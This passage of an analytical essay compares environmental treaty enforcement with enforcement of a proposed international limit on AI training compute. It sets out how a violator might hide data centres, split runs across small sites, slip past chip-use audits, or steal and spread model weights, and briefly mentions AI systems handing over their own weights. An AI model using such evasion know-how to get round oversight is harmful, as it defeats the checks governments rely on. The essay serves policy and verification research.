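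Detection took even longer. The late estimates of April 2007 visibly signalled trouble, but the final decision came a year and two days after the estimates were due. The imbalance is clearer in Canada's case, also from 2008. The enforcement branch took only 62 days to examine a question about Canada's registry and close the case without a finding, but the expert review that raised the question had taken almost 13 months, exceeding its one-year limit. According to the UNFCCC, the committee was worried about a shortage of reviewers.

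A country that sent no report could avoid the fast procedure for even longer, because the short deadlines for deciding a case were of little use until someone had enough information to open one. In October 2008, Luxembourg was nearly three years late with a document on its climate policies. Reviewers had nothing to review, and the committee noted the failure "with increasing concern".

### Waiting to judge the emission limit

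None of the 2008 cases was about how much a country had emitted. Each emission limit applied to the total over a commitment period, so a government could exceed its average in the early years and make up for it later. At the end, it could also buy units from others to cover any remaining excess. The UNFCCC's *Additional period for fulfilling commitments (“true-up period”)* explains that countries could keep buying units for 100 days after the deadline for reviewing the last year's emissions, so even a country far above its limit was not in breach of it until those days had passed.

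For the second commitment period, the calendar in the UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories and other information reported by Parties* (2024) was as follows:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| End of the commitment period | 31 December 2020 |
| Deadline for reviewing the last year's emissions | 1 June 2023 |
| End of the extra period for buying units | 9 September 2023 |
| Final reports due from governments | 24 October 2023 |
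| Reviews of those reports published | 15 April to 10 June 2024 |

If a review on 15 April 2024 had raised a question about a country's emissions, the ordinary procedure could have lasted until 23 December, including the week for assigning the case. The finding would then have come almost four years after the period ended and nearly 12 years after it began. But it would have come only about 15 months after the breach legally started, in September 2023, so the decision time looks acceptable mainly because the treaty sets the start of the breach so late.

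A long wait also gives a government time to leave the treaty. Canada's emissions were far above its limit for 2008–2012. Canada announced its withdrawal from the Protocol in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch therefore never ruled on Canada's emissions.

The facilitative branch was supposed to make up for some of this delay by warning countries during the commitment period. In October 2008, ten months into the first period, its members were still discussing how to give these warnings.

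The last open case concerned Liechtenstein, which had not retired (permanently withdrawn from circulation) enough units to cover its emissions. Its remedies included staff training and better administration, so the cause was probably bureaucratic. Liechtenstein retired the missing units on 9 September 2025, exactly two years after the extra period ended, and the enforcement branch closed the case the next day, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025). The branch had to allow this late retirement as an exception.

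Governments have not agreed on a third commitment period. The committee has no more meetings planned and has asked them to consider its future, including whether to abolish it. Its successor under the Paris Agreement can only help governments comply. UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that the successor held its first direct consultations in 2025, with four governments that had trouble submitting climate plans and reports. The climate regime had a fast enforcement procedure but did not carry it over into its next treaty, which weakens the case for expecting governments to accept one for AI.

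### Could a model be repaid in kind?

A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit lost 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every excess tonne. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell units until the enforcement branch was satisfied that it would meet its next limit.

Suppose a country may emit 500 million tonnes in five years and emits 520 million. At a rate of 1.3, it loses 26 million tonnes of its next allowance, which falls from, say, 480 million to 454 million. The extra 30% works like interest of about 5.4% a year over five years.

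The penalty assumes that a tonne saved later can replace a tonne emitted earlier. This is roughly true for carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the air for a long time and its effect on the climate depends mainly on the total emitted. It does not matter which factory or country makes the saving. The penalty also requires a next period. The rules left the rate for later periods to a future amendment, and without a third period there is no allowance to deduct from. A government that expects a deduction can also bargain for a larger allowance in the next round.

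The most literal equivalent for AI would be to deduct computing from a laboratory's later allowance. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a laboratory that used 4 × 10^24 would exceed the limit by 3 × 10^24. At the Kyoto rate, it would have to give up 3.9 × 10^24 of permitted training later, almost four runs at the full limit, but it would still have the forbidden model. Emissions from different chimneys can be added together, but four smaller training runs are not equivalent to one large one, and cancelling them would not make the large model any less capable.

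A violator could instead give up the time it had gained. If the forbidden run put a laboratory six months ahead, it might have to stop all development for 7.8 months while its competitors continued. This might work under an agreement that slows everyone to a fixed pace. But if the agreement sets a permanent limit, competitors could catch up only by breaking it too, and there would then be two dangerous models.

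Deleting every copy of the model would come closer to undoing the breach, but the factor of 1.3 cannot be applied to deletion. The additional penalty would have to take another form, such as handing over chips, which would at least make another breach harder.

Deducting an excess from a later allowance would suit an AI agreement best where the limit applies to a total. If governments capped the computing that a country may use for AI training each year, a country that went 5% over could make up for it by using less the following year, provided that none of its individual runs was dangerous. The Kyoto penalty could be applied to that case almost unchanged.

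### A rapporteur for threatened campaigners

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an environmental treaty mainly among European and Central Asian countries, gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. It also forbids governments from punishing or harassing anyone for using these rights. A breach of this ban can be over in days, and the harm may be permanent, because the victim may be in prison or dead by the time a committee meets.

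The convention has a compliance committee of independent experts, and any member of the public can complain to it. The committee hears both sides and produces reasoned findings, but this often takes years. In July 2012, police in Belarus detained several opponents of a planned nuclear power station for a few days. The committee received a complaint in 2014 and adopted its findings in 2017. The governments endorsed them that September, more than five years after the arrests. The findings could influence how Belarus treated other campaigners, but they came too late to protect the people in the case.

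In October 2021, the parties added what they called a rapid response mechanism, a Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders. In June 2022, they elected the first one, Michel Forst, who had previously held a similar UN post for human rights defenders. His task is to protect people who are being punished or harassed for using their rights under the convention, or who face an imminent threat of this. They can approach him without first going through their own country's courts.

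Forst can write to the government, use diplomatic contacts, visit the site, speak publicly and alert other international bodies. He cannot issue findings, which remains the committee's job, or binding orders like those some courts can issue while a case is pending. Because he has neither power, he can act on limited evidence. A mistaken letter may embarrass a government, but the government can reply the next day.

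Two cases from 2024 show how fast this procedure can be. On 22 and 23 February, Forst visited activists who were living in trees in southern France to block a motorway between Toulouse and Castres. On 29 February he published his observations, criticised the police for restricting the activists' food and water and keeping them awake, and called for these practices to stop. In July, a British court sentenced the climate activist Daniel Shaw to four years in prison for helping to plan a motorway blockade. Forst publicly condemned the sentence the same day.

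These cases may not be typical. Much of the Rapporteur's work is confidential, and the public cases may be those in which he could move fastest or in which quieter methods had already failed. The British case also shows the limits of the post. Shaw went to prison despite the statement, and his own appeal in court shortened his sentence the following year.

An AI agreement could borrow the idea of separating an early warning from a finding. An official might publicly raise concerns about a suspicious data centre within a day or two, while a committee took longer to decide whether its owner had broken the rules. This would help most with governments that care about their reputation and could still stop the training run. A government that had already decided to train a forbidden model in secret might respond to the warning by speeding up.

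### Escaped organisms

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 under the UN biodiversity convention, regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as seeds with altered genes. Of the environmental breaches discussed so far, an escape of such an organism is the most like a leak of model weights. Seeds and pollen can travel, and each plant that grows from them can produce more. In the early 2000s, a grass engineered to survive a common weedkiller escaped from test fields in the American state of Oregon. The company responsible paid a fine of $500,000 in 2007, but years of effort have not eradicated the grass. (The United States is not a party to the Protocol.)

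Article 17 of the Protocol deals with such emergencies. A government must notify the countries that may be affected as soon as it learns of a release on its territory that may spread to another country and is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. The notice should include the estimated quantity, the organism's relevant traits, the date and circumstances of the release, the possible harm, ways to manage the risk and a person to contact. The government must also consult those countries immediately so that they can decide on emergency measures.

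This duty applies even if no committee has established a breach. The release may be an accident that violates no rule, and the affected countries can start looking for the organism while responsibility is still disputed. The timing condition for this first response therefore doesn't include decision time. The Protocol's compliance committee works at the usual pace of environmental treaties, but the emergency measures do not depend on it.

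The country where the release occurred judges whether the harm is likely to be significant, and it may prefer to wait for better evidence or to say nothing to protect its exports. The phrase "as soon as" also sets no fixed date after which other governments can call the notice late.

A supplementary protocol, in force since 2018, deals with the damage. The operator responsible for the organism must inform the authorities immediately, assess the damage and take measures to contain it. If restoring the previous state is impossible, the operator may have to replace what was lost with other components of biodiversity, in the same place or elsewhere. For example, if an escaped plant has permanently displaced a rare native one, the operator might have to pay to protect a different habitat.

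## A prohibited training run

The hypothetical laboratory whose forbidden run lasted six weeks could have finished much sooner with more chips. The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

*time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)*

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). At an assumed utilization of 40%, a single H100 would need about 29,000 days to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. More chips shorten the time in proportion:

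| Number of H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 73 days |

The larger total is roughly what xAI used for its 2025 model Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. A six-week run would take about 700 H100 chips at the proposed limit and about 350,000 at Grok 4's scale. A violator with newer, faster chips would need fewer.

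None of the environmental committees could have met within three days. The largest runs allow more time. Kyoto's enforcement branch closed its Canadian case in 62 days, so a committee that worked as fast could issue a finding 11 days before the end of a 73-day run if someone reported the run on its first day.

### How long real runs take

For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, the formula gives 68 days. Epoch AI lists a training time of 89 days, which would imply an average utilization of about 30%. Breakdowns explain some of the difference. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

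Epoch AI's list also shows how quickly developers would have passed the proposed limit, assuming that each run went at a steady pace:

| Model | Total FLOP | Length of run | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days | 4.5 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days | 2 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days | 2.3 days |
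| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 6 hours |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG, 2025) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 days | 49 days |

Developers have mostly used additional chips to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. GPT-4 and Grok 3 both took about three months to train, although Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation. A violator in a hurry could instead use the chips to train faster and stop soon after passing the limit.

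When the breach legally begins matters here, as it did under the Kyoto Protocol. If a run becomes illegal only when it passes 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who discover it earlier have no breach to report. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring approval above 10^22 FLOP, a level that Grok 3 would have reached within four minutes. An unapproved run the size of Grok 3's would be in breach almost from the start, so the parties would have nearly all of its 90 days to respond.

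Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it expects this growth to end when runs reach roughly nine months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later, with improved chips and methods. In a simple model, the longest worthwhile run, in years, is 1 divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of the annual growth factors for hardware and software. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and software by a factor of 3, the result is 1 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

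An agreement that slowed this progress would also make long runs more worthwhile. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates a limit of about two years on a violator's run under the draft agreement, assuming that research restrictions only partly work. A longer run would give other governments more time to discover it, but the violator could use fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

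### The warning from a building site

A government that has to build a data centre before it can start a prohibited training run gives the others months of warning. xAI set up its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in 122 days, according to the technology site OODA Loop. Finke based the notice period for leaving an agreement on this pace of about four months. Colossus has held roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, enough to reach the proposed limit in an afternoon.

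Most data centers take longer to build. xAI's second Memphis site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other companies needed around 15 months for comparable clusters, according to Bisnow's property news report *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that reaching one gigawatt, about the electricity use of a million American homes, takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction.

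Outsiders can follow much of this work without anyone's permission. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images of land clearing or from local permits. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, though clouds may hide the site. Sharper images are available only occasionally. Once the roof is finished, Epoch AI assumes by default that installing and connecting the equipment will take 150 days, or longer if the cooling system is still missing. A finished roof would therefore normally give about five months' notice, but xAI built all of Colossus in less time than that.

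Public knowledge of such sites has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American data centres with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2026, Epoch AI also published an assessment of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimating its capacity at 7% of the largest American site's. Most of the sites' owners had no strong reason to hide them, and many had applied for permits or announced their plans. The figures therefore do not show how well the same methods would work against a secret programme.

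Governments also cannot tell from a building site what its chips will do. The draft agreement, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows companies to run existing models, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification study, most chips that can run a model can also train one. Governments can therefore act on the warning only if the agreement makes an undeclared data centre a breach in itself, as the draft does for clusters larger than 16 H100s. The committee would then have several months to decide about the building, rather than the few hours or days it would have once a training run was under way.

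### Hidden sites

Data centres stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report a detection limit of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, based largely on a single open study. The software in that study detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

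The estimate also assumes nobody tries to hide the site. If a government does, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and most of those chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide.

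According to the run-time table, a violator with 1,000 chips, a number that satellites would probably miss, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need 40 years for a run the size of Grok 4. With 10,000 well-hidden chips, the smaller run would take three days and the larger one four years. A hidden site could therefore break the proposed limit much more easily than it could produce a model at today's frontier, at least until training becomes more efficient.

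Teague and colleagues examined whether a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden under the sea. They concluded that supplying power and cooling would be feasible but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Existing underwater capsules are sealed, so technicians cannot repair a failed part until a ship has raised the whole capsule. If breakdowns were as frequent as Meta's, the operator would need a great deal of spare equipment and would lose time.

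Heat sensors would be unlikely to find a running underwater site except in shallow, calm water, but its construction would be conspicuous. Building the capsules takes the same skill as building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and there are only around 60 cable-laying ships in the world. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or ones disguised as ordinary industry.

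In all these cases, searching for the site is more promising than trying to catch the run, because the building, chips and staff are there for months or years, while the breach may last only days. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if new chips go only to monitored sites, governments need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. They could therefore do the slowest part of detection in advance.

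### Existing data centres and small sites

A government that switches a known data centre from permitted work to a forbidden run gives no such warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the operators of these centres record what their chips do, and that inspectors repeat a sample of the recorded work on machines that both sides trust. The inspectors then check whether the remaining unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

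If the compute limit were low, records of chip use would have to be extremely accurate. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the prohibited run would use 0.08% of them, and inspectors who had accounted for 99.9% could still have missed it. A run the size of Grok 4 would use 40% of the year's chip-hours and would be hard to overlook.

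Bookkeeping may also come too late. Koopmanschap and Barten separate methods that catch a forbidden run in progress, such as resident inspectors and cameras, from audits that uncover a false declaration afterwards. An audit cannot stop a run that finished in seven hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the connections between groups of chips as a promising method of prevention. Users would still get their text, but the chips could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that efficient training requires. The centre could not carry out a large run until somebody removed the limits, and inspectors could watch for that.

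Few of the technical methods are ready for use. According to the same study, most will probably need years of research, although engineers might design and test one type of monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that record the chips' data traffic or power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could use these with relatively little preparation, but nobody can predict when an employee will talk. The six checks are designed for runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Two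 thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a quick run just above the proposed limit would be smaller than the runs these checks are designed for.

A violator might also divide a run among many sites, each too small to require registration. Rahman judges this feasible for runs above 10^24 FLOP, though less efficient than using one large data centre. MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that its draft agreement had a gap here. The draft banned such networks, but the owner of a small site could deny belonging to one. MIRI has since added a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters, which it estimates nearly doubles a violator's costs and requires five times as many sites.

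MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. Governments would already have located most chips when the agreement began, many technicians would know about the sites, and inspecting one site might lead to the rest. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites than in monitoring the internet, and notes that longer operations are more likely to be discovered. But a tip may arrive in the first week or the second year, so the parties could not count on detecting the operation by any particular time.

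Violators may also gain an advantage over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the techniques for spreading them keep improving.

### Undoing a finished run

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates losses of control over AI by how hard they would be to reverse. It classes a government's refusal of inspections as reversible, because the government can change its mind, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. It puts the development of a "catastrophically dangerous" model in the worst category, almost impossible to reverse, even if nobody has released the model. Barnett's broad definition of such models includes those that could substantially help build a more harmful successor and those that somebody could modify to do so.

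Barnett's main reason is that other governments could not verify the deletion of every copy. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Developers also save intermediate versions during training to avoid losing the whole run in a breakdown, so many copies may exist before the run ends. Israel could demonstrate its return to compliance with the next year's consumption figures, but a government could not use a yearly figure to prove that a file no longer exists.

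Deleting the weights would not remove the engineers' knowledge either. The run-time table shows that with 10,000 H100s they could replace a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in three days, so deletion would offer little protection if they kept their equipment. Taking away the chips would delay them much longer.

Yet the breach can still be reversed after the model is finished if inspectors were monitoring the data centre before the run began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre. If the only outgoing connection carried 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days. Inspectors who controlled that connection and searched everyone who left could have good grounds for believing that no copy had left the site. They could seal the machines, wait for a finding and then delete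 the weights. Inspectors who arrived only after the run would have to rely on the operator's account of the earlier weeks.

The point of no return therefore depends less on when the run ends than on when the developer can first copy a useful version unobserved. That chance might never come in a closely monitored centre, but in a hidden one it might come halfway through the run, when the developer saves an intermediate version that is already dangerous. Even the six weeks in the example would then be too generous. Unfortunately, a violator is least likely to finish a forbidden run in a closely monitored centre.

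Governments could also leave the weights alone and withhold the chips needed to run them, but this works less well than withholding chips for training. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the best open models occupy one terabyte, so a cluster small enough to escape registration under the draft agreement could run a model of that size. Governments would have to control much smaller clusters, perhaps by requiring chips that stop working unless their licences are renewed, and many buyers already have the chips.

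Withholding chips could still limit the scale of the harm. One copy of a model that can do AI research may be less dangerous than 10,000 copies working in parallel, and running that many would again require a large data centre. Withholding chips would help most if the danger comes from the amount of work the model can do, but it would do little if a single copy could explain how to make a biological weapon.

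Deleting the model would hardly matter for many breaches of the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds the limit, and anyone can download it. If a laboratory secretly trained a similar model today, the parties might be unable to remove every copy, but those copies would add little to what is already available. The parties should still treat the breach as serious, because the laboratory would have shown that it could evade the controls.

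### The falling need for computation

The threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level of ability, cited by Scher and colleagues, is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% range of two to six. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow this progress, and Rahman assumes a reduction of 1.5 times a year under the MIRI draft. These rates have very different consequences for the proposed limit:

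| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 run, three years from now | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches today's 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 18 months | 15 |
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 9 |
| 3 times | 68 days | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 8.5 days | 3.5 |
| 60 times | 12 minutes | 1.5 |

Today the first task would take five years. At the central rate, a single unregistered cluster could do it in about ten weeks by the end of the third year. After almost six years, a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 without exceeding the limit. The last row is probably better evidence of how weak the highest estimates are than of what will happen, since nobody has good reason to expect sixtyfold gains three years in a row.

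The estimates vary so much partly because researchers cannot measure progress directly. One approach is to compare models that reached the same test results with different amounts of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and also examines how much models improved when the amount of computation stayed the same. Those gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's scale of ability, with a median of about 0.4.

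Another difficulty is that better methods and larger runs arrived together. Developers of notable models have increased their computation about fourfold each year. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the measured gains from better methods depend strongly on that scale, so a method may save a much smaller share of the computation in a small run than in a very large one. If so, the usual estimates overstate how much a violator with 1,000 hidden chips would benefit, and small sites would become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests.

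Continued algorithmic progress is also almost impossible to reverse, according to Barnett, who expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Enforcing these could be harder than counting chips, because developing a new idea may take only a few people and a modest experiment. But relatively few researchers can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

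The parties could also lower the limit on a fixed schedule, as the Montreal Protocol does. Dividing it by three each year would bring it to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If the computation needed actually fell sixfold a year, that limit would be eight times too high to give the original protection. It would also be almost as low as the amount Google used in 2019 for its language model T5, so the restrictions would reach many more laboratories, and inspectors would have many more small runs to check.

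## Stolen or published model weights

A violator can also skip the training run and copy a model someone else has trained. With 1,000 H100 chips, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would take 40 years, but a thief could copy a finished model within a day. Inspectors who count chips and measure electricity use would have no reason to notice.

### Copying a terabyte

A computer can check that a copy of the weights matches the original exactly, so a copy of a copy is as good as the original. The owner still has the original after a theft and may never learn that the weights were stolen.

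The best openly available models are roughly one terabyte in size. A file that size takes about 22 hours to transfer over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and about 13 minutes over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second.

Once people start sharing the file, the copies can multiply. If everyone who had the file passed it to someone without a copy each day, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten days and more than a million after twenty. Real files spread less regularly, but the number of copies can still double within a day at first. By contrast, excess CFC-11 in the air shrinks by about 2% a year without any intervention.

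To use the weights, a holder needs chips with enough memory and software to run the model. If the developer has encrypted the file, a thief also needs the key. The memory required varies greatly. In 2023 a user ran the smallest version of Meta's language model LLaMA in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory (gHacks, *Brace for impact*), an amount that a good gaming computer has.

The largest open models are far bigger. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, mentions a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 30 H100s, more than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows without registration. But a holder could compress the weights to half a byte each, losing some accuracy, and the model would then barely fit on 16 chips.

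### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four versions with 7 to 65 billion weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the largest version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so this version needed roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow a run of that size with approval and monitoring.

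From 24 February, Meta offered the LLaMA weights only to researchers in universities, governments and other organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A week later, on 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. CyberScoop reports that the link spread quickly and that someone proposed adding it to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

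The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. At two bytes per weight, the four versions total about 236 gigabytes, which would take a little over five hours to download on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

Users also put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models, and Meta asked both to remove them. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced one of these requests and invited Meta and the user who uploaded the model to discuss it in public. On 20 March, a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named a project called llama-dl. Within about a day, GitHub applied the request to the project and its copies, 403 in all.

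By then the weights had been available for more than two weeks. The requests made them harder to find on two popular sites, but Meta could not recall the copies on private computers or stop people from sharing them through BitTorrent. Its legal position was also uncertain. Lawyers still disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, according to @IT.

In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that open models "will always be available to bad actors" once released (US Senate, 2023). As an example of what Meta could no longer control, they noted that LLaMA wrote a message in which a scammer posed as someone's son and asked for money, while OpenAI's ChatGPT refused.

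After LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023), and in July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Less than five months after the leak, people could lawfully download a better model. The episode shows that a company can do little to recall leaked weights, but it is weak evidence about how much harm a leak can do, because LLaMA was not very dangerous.

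Meta took weeks to send the GitHub notice, but a case from 2024 makes it doubtful that a faster response would have worked. Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere. Microsoft acted too late to prevent this even though it had discovered its own mistake, needed nobody's ruling and controlled the original page, which are more favourable conditions than any treaty committee will have.

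### No confirmed theft of a frontier model

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft or leak of the weights of a leading closed model (one that people can use only through its developer's service) in 2025 or 2026. The best-known leak of the period involved documents. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including draft announcements of the unreleased model Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Readers learned that the model existed and was supposedly strong at hacking, but they could not run it.

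This is only modest reassurance, because a state that had stolen weights would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how an employee with bad intentions might get an AI system to hand over its own weights to a foreign government, and calls AI companies' cybersecurity lacking. It does not report an actual case. As early as 2024, RAND called for much larger investments in protecting weights in case AI systems rapidly became more capable.

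Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had done this without permission. @IT reports that the American developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service because the copyright question is unclear. An agreement that protected only the weight files would not cover distillation.

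### One secret copy or a public download

A government that steals weights has a reason to guard them, because sharing them would give away its lead and might expose its spies. An anonymous user who publishes weights wants as many people as possible to have them. The two breaches leave other governments with different options:

| What others could limit | One state holds a secret copy | Anyone can download the weights |
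|---|---|---|
| Further spread | Often, since the state also wants to prevent it | Hardly at all |
| Hosting | No, since the state can use its own data centres | On large sites and commercial services, but not through BitTorrent |
| Access to chips | Only if the state relies on imports or accepts inspections | Use on a large scale, but not by individuals |

Hosting matters more for today's models than it did for LLaMA. According to @IT, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is too large to run realistically on one's own machines. Most people who want to use such a model therefore pay a company to run it for them. If governments forbade these companies to offer a leaked model, casual users would lose access, but a criminal group could still run it on a few rented chips.

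Inspectors might also notice a stolen model in a declared data centre. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, checks on many different rules would depend on identifying which models, data and code a centre has used. A thief that wanted to run thousands of copies in a declared centre would have to disguise them as permitted work. But a state could study the stolen model with little risk of detection on a cluster too small for such checks.

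Theft and publication also differ in how quickly other governments would find out. They would probably learn of a publication within hours or days, because whoever posts the weights wants people to find them, but by then it may be too late to stop the spread. They might take years to discover a secret theft, but even then they could try to prevent the thief from leaking the weights. A theft is irreversible mainly in the advantage it gives the thief, whereas publication is close to physically irreversible.

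An agreement would also have to settle whether publishing weights is a breach. Many developers publish theirs deliberately, and according to @IT, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models within days of its publication in the summer of 2026. Governments might allow publication below some level of ability and forbid it above that level. A developer could then break the rule openly, and the breach would be easy to establish, but only after the weights were public.

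### Does a leaked model become harmless?

Those who worry less about leaks expect a leaked model to fall behind quickly. Newer models overtake it, defenders repair the weaknesses it can exploit, and after some months anyone can lawfully download something equally good. On this view the leak only brings forward what would have happened anyway:

*extra harm = harm per month × months until an equivalent model would have been public*

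Researchers can estimate the second factor by comparing new open models with older closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

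Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 as well. More recent comparisons come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The estimates are fairly close together:

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Behind closed models by |
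|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

These figures are less precise than they look. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 152, but its plausible range of 148 to 159 overlaps with that of GPT-5.5, a much stronger closed model. Averages can also hide a weakness on the hardest problems. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in Google's Chrome browser, and The Decoder reports that the model trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open models will match the large jump two closed models made in April 2026.

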